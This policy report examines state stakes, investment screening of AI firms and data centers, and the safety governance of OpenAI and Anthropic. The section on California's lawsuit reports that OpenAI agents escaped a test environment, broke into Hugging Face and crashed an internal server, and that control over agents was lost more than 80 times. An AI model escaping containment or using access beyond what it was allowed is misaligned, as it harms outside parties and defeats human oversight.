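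Foreign customers may react to that possibility before any government acts on it. *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* (2026) argues that distrust of the American and Chinese governments is likely to make other countries want AI of their own. Intel also warned its investors that government ownership could hurt its foreign business, which brought in 76 percent of its 2024 revenue.

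### Testing R Street's historical cases

R Street claims that government ownership of important technology companies "reliably produces stagnation, cronyism, and competitive decline", and cites three European cases in support. It calls partial stakes "golden shares", but all three cases mainly concern ordinary stock. The only true golden share it discusses is the one in US Steel.

R Street's first case is Deutsche Telekom, in which the German government kept a large stake after privatizing it in 1996. R Street blames that stake for Germany's slow broadband, because state backing let the company protect its old copper network. But Britain's fully private BT was also slow to replace copper with fiber. The evidence for the conflict of interest is better than the evidence for R Street's broader claim. In 2007 Germany limited its regulator's power over new telecom markets, which helped Deutsche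 Telekom keep rivals off its new high-speed network. Two years later the European Court of Justice ruled that the limit broke EU law.

Airbus is a poor example of the claim. R Street itself calls the results mixed, since European governments succeeded in creating a rival to Boeing, but they also interfered in the company. The A380 ran more than two years late, partly because engineers in France and Germany had used incompatible design software, and the two countries' leaders then bargained over which plants would lose jobs. The quarrel is a useful warning for any plan in which several governments own one AI developer, but it is less relevant to a 5 percent stake held by one government.

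Renault is the strongest of the three. In April 2015, the French state spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake temporarily from 15 to almost 20 percent. Renault's board wanted to keep one vote per share by opting out of a law France had passed that doubles the votes of long-term shareholders, including the state. The board's resolution to do so needed a two-thirds majority, and the votes from the state's new shares helped defeat it.

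R Street describes the result as "limitless political control", but France agreed in December 2015 to limit its votes on most matters after Renault's partner Nissan objected to the state's growing influence. If the American government held 5 percent of OpenAI, it could not gain similar influence by buying more stock, because the foundation would still appoint the directors. Congress would have to change the voting rules, as the Sanders bill would.

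R Street also makes two claims that are hard to reconcile. It argues that political influence turns even a minority stake into control "regardless of the equity percentage", but it cites research from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in which problems grow with the degree of state ownership. If the research is right, a 5 percent stake should do less damage than a 50 percent one. Intel's agreement counts against the first claim too, since it requires the government to support the board in most votes. But the agreement does not limit the government's use of export controls, tariffs or new subsidies to influence Intel.

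## Screening applied to AI companies and data centers

Governments that own no stock in an AI company can still influence it by deciding who may own it. In April 2026 China ordered Meta to give up Manus, a start-up that Meta had bought four months earlier for about $2 billion. France attached a condition to the sale of a data center company, and the United States reviewed a Gulf company's stake in an AI chip maker. These governments wanted to keep technology or control at home or away from a rival. None of them has published a condition that would make an AI model safer.

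### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research or coding with little supervision. Its founders started in Wuhan and Beijing and released the agent in March 2025. That spring Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, led a $75 million investment that valued Manus at about $500 million, according to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026). American critics objected to US money funding a Chinese competitor. Manus then cut its Chinese staff and moved its headquarters and core employees to Singapore.

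The move let Manus avoid both American limits on investing in Chinese AI and Chinese limits on sending intellectual property and capital abroad, according to Crellin in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (2026). Meta announced its purchase of Manus on December 30, 2025, and said no Chinese owners would remain.

On January 8 China's commerce ministry said it would check whether the sale complied with Chinese rules on exports, technology transfers and outbound investment. In March the Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China. If the report is correct, officials had leverage over the people Meta most wanted to employ, regardless of where the company was registered.

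On April 27 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, published a one-line order. It prohibited foreign investment in Manus and told the parties "to withdraw the acquisition transaction". Meta replied that the purchase had "complied fully with applicable law".

The NDRC gave no reasons, but the order came from its office for foreign investment security reviews. The rules this office applies took effect in 2021 and cover two groups of deals. In defense industries and near military sites, a foreign investor must file before closing even if it will not gain control. In a longer list of sectors, including key technologies and important internet services, the investor must file if it will own more than half of the equity or have significant influence over the company. The office has 15 business days to decide whether to review a deal. A general review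 then takes up to 30 business days, and an in-depth review takes 60 or more.

Nobody filed the Manus deal for review. Withers says the rules set no specific penalty for failing to file, and the most the office can do is make the parties restore the company to its earlier state. Most foreign investors therefore saw little benefit in filing. They may now think differently, because the Manus case was the first time China had used the rules to unwind a completed deal, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026).

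China could have used other laws, but they were less suitable. Export controls and data rules do not let officials reverse a change of ownership. Competition law does, but the regulator would have needed evidence of harm to competition and would have had to publish its reasoning. O'Melveny also notes that the order named the Manus "project" rather than a particular legal entity, seemingly to cover the Chinese business behind the Singapore registration.

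By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems, and the founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back, according to Stan in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026). A week later, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) described a $2 billion plan involving early investors HSG, ZhenFund and Tencent. Manus was also considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. The final terms do not appear to be public.

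In August Manus said it would delete data certain users had generated since December 29, according to AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026). On September 1 it announced that it was independent again, with Xiao, Ji and the third founder, Zhang Tao, still in charge, as 程 reported in *Manus宣布恢复独立运营* (2026).

Manus was probably easier to separate from its buyer, Meta, than a frontier developer would be. Its agent runs on models that other companies trained, so Meta had no Manus model weights to return, though Meta's engineers did have months to study how the agent worked.

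The order had nothing to do with the agent's safety, but China's approach suggests how a government could respond if a developer moved abroad to escape safety requirements. Commentators cited by Withers think officials looked at where the algorithms, engineers and training data came from. Another government could write such tests into its screening law, but it would have trouble enforcing them once the staff had left, unless it was also willing to stop engineers from traveling.

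### American capital in Chinese AI

China has also tried to block American investments in advance. On April 24, three days before the Manus order, Bloomberg Law's *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* (2026) reported that the NDRC and other agencies had told several private companies to refuse US capital unless the government explicitly approved it. One was Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models and was considering a stock market listing. Other press reports named ByteDance and the model developer StepFun.

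These reports rely on unnamed sources, and the agencies do not seem to have published the instruction. It appears meant to keep American owners out of leading Chinese developers. It goes further than the review rules because a company would need approval even for a small stake that gave the investor no influence.

The United States also restricts outbound investment in companies in or connected to China. Its rule, which took effect on January 2, 2025, prohibits some investments and requires investors to notify the Treasury of others, but does not set up a review of each deal, as Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026) explains. How the rule treats an AI investment depends partly on how many computing operations the company used to train its model.

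| What the Chinese company develops | Rule for American investors |
|---|---|
| A model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Prohibited |
| A model trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, mainly on biological sequence data | Prohibited |
| A system intended for military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use | Prohibited |
| Any other model trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations | Must notify |

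Pillsbury's *Prohibited and Notifiable Transactions* lists the prohibited categories. Investors must also notify the Treasury about some systems below the thresholds for a ban, such as those for controlling robots. The main threshold matches the one in the Sanders bill. The threshold is lower for biological data, such as DNA sequences, which makes sense because a fairly small specialized model might help someone design a pathogen.

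This rule applies based on what a company is training, while CFIUS mainly considers what rights an investor will gain. An American cannot buy even a small private stake in a Chinese developer whose model was trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The rule also covers joint ventures, some loans, and new facilities that Americans build in China, whereas CFIUS generally cannot review new facilities that foreigners build in the United States. The rule exempts publicly traded shares and some investments in funds.

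The US Treasury received only about 100 notifications in the first 21 months of its outbound investment program, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). That figure excludes investments that Americans abandoned because of the rule, and deterring those investments may be the rule's larger effect.

Congress wrote the outbound investment program into law in December 2025 and extended it to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. On October 22, 2026, the Treasury proposed dropping the compute thresholds. Under the proposal, Americans could no longer invest in a covered company that develops any AI system, or "super intelligence system" in the Treasury's new wording, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). The ban would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would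 still exclude stock purchases and many other financial investments, according to Wiseman and Tang's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026).

Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, which makes it hard to identify advanced models with any single benchmark. The new definition includes agent software, robots, self-driving vehicles and drones. The public can comment until December 7, and the statute requires a final rule by March 13, 2027. The old thresholds apply until a new rule takes effect.

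Manus illustrates two weaknesses in the current rule. First, a company that builds an agent on other companies' models may do very little training itself, so it could become well known without crossing a compute threshold. Second, according to Rhodium Group, the Treasury struggled to justify reviewing Benchmark's investment because Manus had moved its legal home to Singapore. The proposal would take into account where a company does most of its business, and would cover companies whose management a Chinese person or body can direct by contract.

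Safety regulators could not simply copy the flat ban, because they have to choose which models to evaluate. They would still need a threshold, perhaps one combining compute with test results. The Treasury can treat every AI system alike because it wants to keep American money and expertise from rival countries. The outbound rule also gives Chinese developers no reason to be careful, since Americans may not fund a developer above the threshold however well it tests its models.

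### Gulf money in American AI

Gulf funds have kept investing in American developers since their first stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. MGX of Abu Dhabi was one of the leading investors in Anthropic's $30 billion funding round of February 2026. No Gulf fund appears to have a board seat at either company, and no mitigation agreement for these stakes has become public. If the investors have no special rights, CFIUS has no power to require such an agreement.

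Such investors may still have influence. In a 2025 memo to employees that Wired obtained, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he wanted Gulf investors to have a purely financial role but warned that the prospect of further investment could give them "soft power" over the company. Even if CFIUS keeps a director out of a meeting, managers may still consider what a future investor would like.

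The best-known American review of Gulf investment in AI concerned Cerebras, a Californian company that designs very large AI chips. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, agreed to buy $335 million of Cerebras shares. American officials had worried about G42's past ties to Chinese companies, including Huawei. Cerebras and G42 notified CFIUS, then changed the deal so that G42 would receive only non-voting shares, and argued that the revised deal no longer needed a review.

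The case was still open when Cerebras filed to go public in September 2024, and it delayed the listing. Cerebras announced at the end of March 2025 that CFIUS had cleared the investment. Any conditions are confidential. The delay shows that CFIUS has some bargaining power even where its jurisdiction is doubtful, because a company that wants to go public needs to settle the question first.

G42 was more important to Cerebras as a customer than as a shareholder, providing 87 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2024. A customer that important can influence which products a company builds, even if its shares carry no votes. CFIUS reviews investments and has no general power over large orders. The government can use export licenses to restrict which chips G42 receives, but those licenses depend on the goods and their destination, and do not govern how Cerebras is run.

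MGX also belongs to a consortium that agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers, an American operator, for roughly $40 billion. IB Interview Questions, a finance training site, uses the deal to illustrate the conflict between the industry's need for foreign capital and the government's security concerns. Whether CFIUS can review MGX's part in the purchase depends on the rights MGX gains.

Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official who leads CFIUS, said in June 2026 that AI was "top of mind" and that his staff were looking at data centers as well as models (MLex, 2026). They ask, for example, whether someone could misuse a model trained on personal data and whether a technology could become a weapon. Kirkland & Ellis (2026) expects data centers and large power systems to receive disproportionate attention.

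To answer Pilkerton's question about weapons, officials need to know what a model can do. Testing before release should show this too. If CFIUS hires people who can judge a model's capabilities, they could also help other parts of the government. But in its own cases, CFIUS uses the answer only to assess the risk from a particular foreign investor.

### France's condition on Exaion

France has used screening to secure a stake for a domestic investor in a foreign-owned data center company. In August 2025 MARA, a Bitcoin miner based in Florida, agreed to buy 64 percent of Exaion from EDF, France's state-owned electricity company, for $168 million. Exaion runs data centers and offers cloud and AI services. The government examined the sale for risks to French sovereignty and cleared it on condition that a French investor take a stake, according to Bloomberg Law's *France Clears Sale of EDF Data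 Center Unit to Bitcoin Miner MARA* (2026).

That investor was NJJ Capital, which belongs to the telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel. NJJ agreed to buy 10 percent of MARA's French unit, which holds the 64 percent of Exaion, so its indirect share of Exaion is only 6.4 percent. EDF (2026) announced on February 20 that the sale had closed and described a board of eight. MARA and EDF's investment arm appoint three directors each, NJJ appoints one, and Exaion's chief executive has the last seat.

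MARA therefore owns most of the company but chooses fewer than half of its directors. The four directors chosen by EDF and NJJ could block a proposal by voting together, unless Exaion's rules give someone a casting vote. They would need another vote to pass a proposal of their own. EDF did not describe the board seats as a government requirement, so the shareholders may have agreed on them for commercial reasons.

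The reported condition covers only who owns part of MARA's French unit. It does not limit who can rent Exaion's computers or what they can train on them, or require security checks or incident reports. The ministry may have obtained other promises in private. But a French owner does not guarantee that anyone will examine customers' models, and Niel has business reasons to want the data centers full.

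Niel's stake also does not remove the company from American influence. MARA must obey American law, which can require companies to hand over data they control even when the servers are abroad. To keep sensitive data from American authorities, French ministers would need rules on who can access it, whatever a minority shareholder's nationality.

### Owners, operators and tenants

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* that a data center's location is a poor guide to which governments have legal authority over it. They collected public information on 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States, spread across 123 countries and worth $360 billion in total. For each project, they looked for the operator, meaning the company that ran the site or provided cloud services there, and separately recorded the owners, funders and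 hardware suppliers.

American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 percent of the investment. Among projects described as AI projects, the American share of investment was 56 percent. Projects in which an American company had any role, including as owner, funder or supplier, accounted for 68 percent of all investment. Operators known to come from the host country accounted for only 11 percent, not counting Chinese operators in China. Foreign companies therefore often run a country's domestic data centers.

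Richardson and colleagues estimate that the United States might claim legal authority over 76 percent of the world's computing capacity. They start with another firm's estimate that 54 percent is on American soil, then add 48 percent of the remainder. The figure is very rough because the researchers could not identify an operator for 36 percent of the investment, Chinese projects are hard to find, and the data end in the third quarter of 2024. They also stress that a legal claim is not the same as control, because the host country may have a competing claim and the company may not cooperate.

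The study did not count tenants, the customers who use the computers. Owners, operators and tenants have different options for dealing with a dangerous model, and American screening applies to them differently.

| Role | What the company can do | When CFIUS can review a foreign company in this role |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the site | Choose who leases the building and set terms for its use | When it buys an existing business, or land near a listed site |
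| Operator | Keep records of computer use and cut off a customer | When it buys control of an American operator, or gains special rights in a sensitive one |
| Tenant | Train a model, test it and decide whether to release it | Generally never, if it only rents computing time |

American investment screening is least likely to cover the company with the most power over a model. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report certain large training runs. That approach applies to tenants directly, even if no one buys a share.

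New data center sites escape screening because the laws were developed to stop foreign buyers from acquiring a company's existing secrets, data or supplies, and an undeveloped site has none. But a data center can become sensitive later without another investment. The foreign investors SoftBank and MGX were among the first backers of Stargate, OpenAI's program to build new data centers in the United States. If a foreign investor owned such a site and an American developer leased it and moved its model weights there, the risk of theft might increase, but CFIUS would not normally have a purchase to review.

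Other rules may fill part of this gap, but the United States has no single framework for data centers. According to Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026), operators face a mixture of rules on investment, data, exports and supply chains. State legislators also introduced more than 300 data center bills in the first weeks of 2026, according to ArentFox Schiff's *From Server Farms to Security Concerns*. A state could set security standards for new sites as a condition of building permits, which apply to American and foreign owners alike.

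When a foreign company buys an American data center operator, CFIUS could ask the operator to verify its customers' identities, protect stored model weights and keep records of large training runs, because the new owner might misuse its access to the servers. But these duties would bind only that operator, so a customer that disliked them could move its next training run to a competitor.

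## Safety terms already attached to ownership at OpenAI and Anthropic

No government that screened an AI deal has published a condition about model safety, but the attorneys general of Delaware and California persuaded OpenAI to accept several in October 2025. They relied on charity law, so they could act without a foreign buyer. Anthropic voluntarily set up a similar arrangement through a trust that elects most of its directors.

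### Why OpenAI needed the states' consent

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A charity has no shareholders who can sue if its directors give away its assets, so the state attorney general acts for the people the charity is supposed to serve. For OpenAI, those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

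In 2024 OpenAI planned a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review that October and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. She worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who had authority because California also supervises out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets there.

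OpenAI then revised its plan so that the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, would control a new public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. OpenAI also had a financial reason to settle with the states, because half of a planned $40 billion investment from SoftBank depended on the restructuring.

Jennings and Bonta could have tried to stop OpenAI's restructuring because it reorganized charitable assets. They could not have challenged a restructuring of Anthropic on those grounds, because its founders set it up as a company.

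### The foundation's stock and its safety committee

The terms are in a memorandum that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with OpenAI, and Delaware obtained very similar terms. The foundation's power over the company's board comes from Class N common stock, a special class of shares.

The company also needs the foundation's written approval to sell material assets, change its mission or, with narrow exceptions, issue other stock with the right to vote for directors. It would probably need the foundation's approval to give the federal government a share that comes with a board seat, like the one the government has in US Steel.

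A safety and security committee of the foundation's board has three main powers. It can:

- review how the company handles safety and security when it develops and deploys models;
- approve or refuse company actions that relate to safety and security, under a separate contract;
- require measures to reduce a risk, including halting a release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

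Because the committee can halt a release, nobody has to settle in advance which test result would justify a delay, as they would in a mitigation agreement. But the outcome then depends on the committee's judgment. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't be a director of the company, though he may attend its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

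When the company's directors decide safety and security matters, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. This goes further than the usual duty of directors at a public benefit corporation, and it protects them legally if they delay a valuable model.

Kolter testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had formally requested two model delays and caused others by asking for more data. He said he had met no resistance, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers who criticized the restructuring. The models and the reasons for the delays are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the delays prevented any harm.

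The memorandum mentions halting releases but not training runs, which matters because a model can do damage before its release. The committee's right to approve safety decisions might also cover training, but OpenAI has not published the contract that sets out this right.

### What the attorneys general can learn and enforce

The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, a reduction in the rights of its Class N stock, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a change at the foundation's expense. The foundation must also give him advance notice of any material change to the safety committee's authority.

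These notices concern the company's structure, and OpenAI does not have to notify the attorney general before it releases a model. The memorandum also contains no specific duty to report safety incidents or admit outside auditors. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and OpenAI must provide "timely information about its operations" for those meetings. But he has an express right to demand further material information only when he is reviewing one of the notified changes.

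The San Francisco Superior Court decides disputes between the parties, but the memorandum sets no fines. A court could easily check some of the promises, such as the one to publish a yearly report on the mission. OpenAI also promised that within a year, at least one director besides Kolter would serve only on the foundation's board. It had not named one by early September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, although it still had until late October.

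The duty to consider only the mission would be much harder to enforce, because a judge would have to work out why directors made a decision. Bonta is also in a weaker bargaining position than in 2025, when OpenAI needed him not to object, because he now has to persuade a court.

### California's lawsuit

The arrangement faced a serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI employees had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later.

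It is not publicly known whether anyone told the safety committee about these earlier problems. The committee's power over releases would not have helped, because OpenAI was still testing the models. The committee would have needed to use its broader authority over safety practices, which it could do only if it knew about the problems.

On November 16, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company. The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute as the grounds, but not a breach of the 2025 memorandum. The opening paragraphs, which don't mention the memorandum, allege that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested, without proper oversight, models it knew to be dangerous.

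*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It also pointed to the technical reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since the attack.

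Bonta may still use the 2025 commitments as evidence. But general law serves his purpose better because it provides for civil penalties and does not require him to show that directors put profit ahead of the mission. He could also use it against a developer that had never been a charity. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Florida's attorney general, who had no part in the restructuring agreements, filed a similar suit against OpenAI in June.

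The complaint suggests that the memorandum's information rights were too weak, because the meetings it required evidently did not give the state the records it wanted. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but allegedly refused to provide details of all the incidents. The state says OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office.

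A statute can also be easier to enforce than a company's own safety policy. OpenAI can face penalties under California's SB 53 if it fails to follow its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026. Not For Private Gain calls that framework a weaker version of OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, because it applies mostly to models that outsiders use, while the older policy also covers models used inside the company. The safety committee could usefully go beyond what the law requires by insisting on the stricter policy.

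### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares, Class T common stock. At first the stock let the trustees elect a growing number of directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 before the company's stock market listing, describes the newer terms. The trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. Its stock pays no dividends and carries no other votes on general shareholder matters. The founders' special share, called Class F, gives them a majority of the votes on those matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

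The trust also has to fill its seats to hold a majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that in early October 2026 the trust was entitled to fill four of the board's seven seats but had left one vacant. The board therefore had three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

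Class T stock lets the trustees choose directors but does not give them a vote on a model's release. To stop a release, they would have to persuade or replace the directors they elected, which could take longer than the release itself. Anthropic's directors must also balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of people it affects. OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty on safety, at least formally.

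Before the listing, converting the trust's stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholders. loops presumed that the trust agreement, which is not public, also gave shareholders a way to dissolve the trust.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the filing's new terms as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust (Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The company planned to give employees a separate class of stock with votes on limited matters. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to take over after that.

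An override has some merit, because a small group of trustees could make a bad decision that nobody else could correct. But the trust is most useful when it disagrees with management, and then the founders would oppose it. They would need only the employees' support to override it, and many employees own Anthropic shares that might lose value if the trust delayed a model.

### How these shares differ from a state's golden share

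| | US Steel's golden share | OpenAI's Class N stock | Anthropic's Class T stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | President Trump, then two federal departments | OpenAI Foundation | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Powers | Veto listed decisions and appoint one director | Appoint and remove all directors and approve major corporate changes; the foundation's safety committee can halt releases | Elect and remove a majority of directors |
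| Information | A government director and monitoring under the mitigation agreement | The safety committee's chair attends company board meetings and receives board information | The directors it elects; the trust agreement is not public |
| Removal | No end date | Only the foundation's board can decide to give up the stock | Founders and employees together can overrule the trust |
| Accountability | Voters, and possibly the courts | Attorneys general, who act for the charity's beneficiaries | Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors |

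The two AI arrangements give their holders much more power over the board than the government has at US Steel. With one director, the government can be outvoted on any decision it cannot veto, whereas the foundation could replace OpenAI's whole board. But the government did not create US Steel and has its own staff to monitor the company, while OpenAI's business grew out of the foundation and Anthropic created its own trust.

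### Whether the overseers are independent and informed

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that when OpenAI restructured, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", arguing that the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony about delayed models partly rebuts this by showing that the safety committee can get a model delayed, but it doesn't show whether the committee would succeed if the delay were very expensive.

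Critics still have reason to worry about the rest of the foundation's board. As of September 2026, every member except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Two directors appointed that summer run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that ensured safety.

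Directors who sit on both the foundation's board and the company's might have to judge, for the foundation, decisions they had approved for the company. OpenAI can reply that Sam Altman is the only director who works for the company, and that people on both boards know its business well. These directors must also take yearly training on their separate duties.

Kolter doesn't have that conflict, but he can't examine every model himself. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the safety committee's members work part-time. The memorandum entitles the foundation to use the company's employees and technology for free. That could provide expertise, but the committee would then depend on people who work for the company it is checking.

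Anthropic addresses the independence problem by choosing trustees with no financial stake in the company. It describes them as experts in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Trustees who do not profit from a release may be more willing to delay it, but they also need to know when a model is dangerous.

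OpenAI may have to revisit its terms soon, because it reportedly plans to list its shares in 2027 or earlier. The Economic Security Project says a coalition of critics has asked Attorney General Bonta to reconsider the memorandum before then. If the listing would materially reduce the rights of the foundation's stock, the foundation would have to give California 21 days' notice. The notice could give Bonta another chance to ask for incident reports and outside audits while OpenAI still wanted something from him.

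## Capture: when ownership powers serve other interests

California used its leverage over OpenAI's restructuring to obtain safety commitments. Officials can use the same kind of leverage to help a friendly company, win an election or raise money. Capture means using a public power for a private, partisan or purely fiscal interest instead of its stated purpose.

In a case of capture, the people responsible for a decision give a lawful reason for it but act on another. This makes capture harder to see than an honest error, such as blocking a harmless investor after misreading the evidence. It is also harder to see than an open political choice, such as a legislature's vote to keep steel mills in domestic hands to save jobs, which voters can punish. Because the people responsible may also believe the lawful reason, outsiders can seldom prove capture. They have to look at who asked for the decision,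 who gained from it and how well the stated reasons fit the facts.

### Qualcomm's request for a review

Broadcom, a chip maker then based in Singapore, tried to buy Qualcomm of California against the wishes of Qualcomm's board. It asked Qualcomm's shareholders to replace most of the directors at a meeting on March 6, 2018. Buyer and target normally file with CFIUS together, but on January 29 Qualcomm filed a notice on its own, according to a chronology in the National Law Review.

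Broadcom complained that Qualcomm had kept the filing secret through two meetings in February. Meyer (2018) reported that Broadcom called the filing "a blatant, desperate act" to protect the board. On March 4 the Treasury began a broader review of its own, and Qualcomm postponed the shareholders' vote. President Trump blocked the takeover on March 12 and barred Broadcom's candidates from Qualcomm's board.

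Broadcom was a foreign company with strong American ties. Its shares traded on Nasdaq, its largest shareholders were American institutions, and it was about to move its legal home to the United States, as the law firm Freshfields (2018) pointed out. The move might have put the bid beyond CFIUS's reach.

The government also had a serious case. *CFIUS Details Concerns Over Broadcom's Qualcomm Bid* (Stanley, 2018) reports that CFIUS feared the $117 billion takeover would weaken American influence over 5G standards and disrupt Defense Department contracts. *Letter from Treasury Department to Broadcom and Qualcomm regarding CFIUS* (2018) shows that CFIUS had heard from both companies. CFIUS later accused Broadcom of breaking its rules three times by taking steps toward the move without proper notice, according to *Broadcom's hostile bid for Qualcomm confirmed as a security risk* (Fox Business).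 But outsiders could not weigh most of CFIUS's concerns because they were classified (BNN Bloomberg, 2018).

Qualcomm's directors had a selfish reason to ask CFIUS for a review, though CFIUS may still have been right to open one. Other companies noticed that the request worked. The law firm Hughes Hubbard's *Broadcom-Qualcomm Blocked Deal Shows Expanding CFIUS Reach in High-Tech Sector* suggested that American technology companies could use the lessons of the case to fend off hostile foreign bids. An AI developer could report a rival's foreign investors to CFIUS and benefit from the delay, even if CFIUS eventually cleared the investment.

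### Nippon Steel under two presidents

Cleveland-Cliffs, an American steelmaker, bid for US Steel in 2023 with the support of the United Steelworkers union, but Nippon Steel offered more. The union opposed the Japanese purchase from the start. In March 2024, before CFIUS had finished its review, President Biden said US Steel should remain American-owned. The union endorsed him for reelection within a week. US Steel is headquartered in Pennsylvania, a state that both parties needed to win, and Trump had already promised to block the sale.

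The CFIUS agencies could not agree on a recommendation before Biden blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel. The companies sued, arguing that he had made up his mind for political reasons. In a second lawsuit, they accused Cleveland-Cliffs, its chief executive and the union's president of conspiring to stop the sale, which the defendants denied. The takeover closed before a court decided whether either accusation was true.

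Biden's defenders could reply that the country needs steel for its defense, and point to CFIUS's warning about production cuts. The election was over by January 2025, so the decision could no longer win him votes. But he had announced his conclusion before the officials responsible for assessing the evidence had reached theirs, and the buyer came from a close ally.

Trump then approved the purchase in return for a golden share and investment promises that Nippon Steel had raised step by step. His defenders can argue that he got security terms Biden had not. The union said it was "disappointed" by the reversal and complained that nobody had published all the terms, according to the Associated Press' *Trump would have unique control over US Steel’s decision-making under Nippon ‘partnership’*. The article also noted that so much control could draw Trump into the union's pay talks just before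 the midterm elections.

Two presidents made opposite decisions about the same buyer and the same mills. The reversal alone does not prove capture, since the terms of the deal had changed. But neither president published enough evidence to show how much the security risk had mattered, and both had taken a position during their campaigns, before hearing from CFIUS.

### Italy's conditions on a bank merger

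Italy extended its golden powers to banking in 2020. In April 2025 the government used them to impose conditions on UniCredit's €15 billion offer for Banco BPM. Both banks were Italian, as the lawyer De Falco (2025) stressed.

Chambers' *Corporate M and A 2026* (2026) lists the four main conditions. UniCredit had to maintain its loan-to-deposit ratio in Italy for five years, maintain its project finance, keep the fund manager Anima invested in Italian securities, and leave Russia by January 2026. The condition on Russia had the clearest link to security, because ministers wanted to stop Banco BPM's deposits from helping Russia's economy during its war against Ukraine. The lending conditions look more like ordinary economic policy.

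Ministers had hoped to merge Banco BPM with Monte dei Paschi di Siena, a bank the state had rescued and still partly owned, but UniCredit's bid upset that plan, according to Za and Fonte in *UniCredit dropped appeal against Italy-set terms for Banco BPM bid, document shows*. This gave ministers a reason to want the bid to fail, though it doesn't show that they wrote the conditions for that purpose. Deputy Prime Minister Matteo Salvini defended the government's intervention by calling banking a strategic asset, Il Sole 24 Ore reported.

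On July 12, 2025, a regional court in Rome struck down the requirements on project finance and the five-year term for the lending ratio but upheld the conditions on Russia and Anima, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *UniCredit, the Tar partially upholds the Golden Power appeal*. The court accepted "economic security" as part of national security, according to the law firm CBA's *Golden Power* (2025). That is a very broad reading, since almost any large company matters to the economy.

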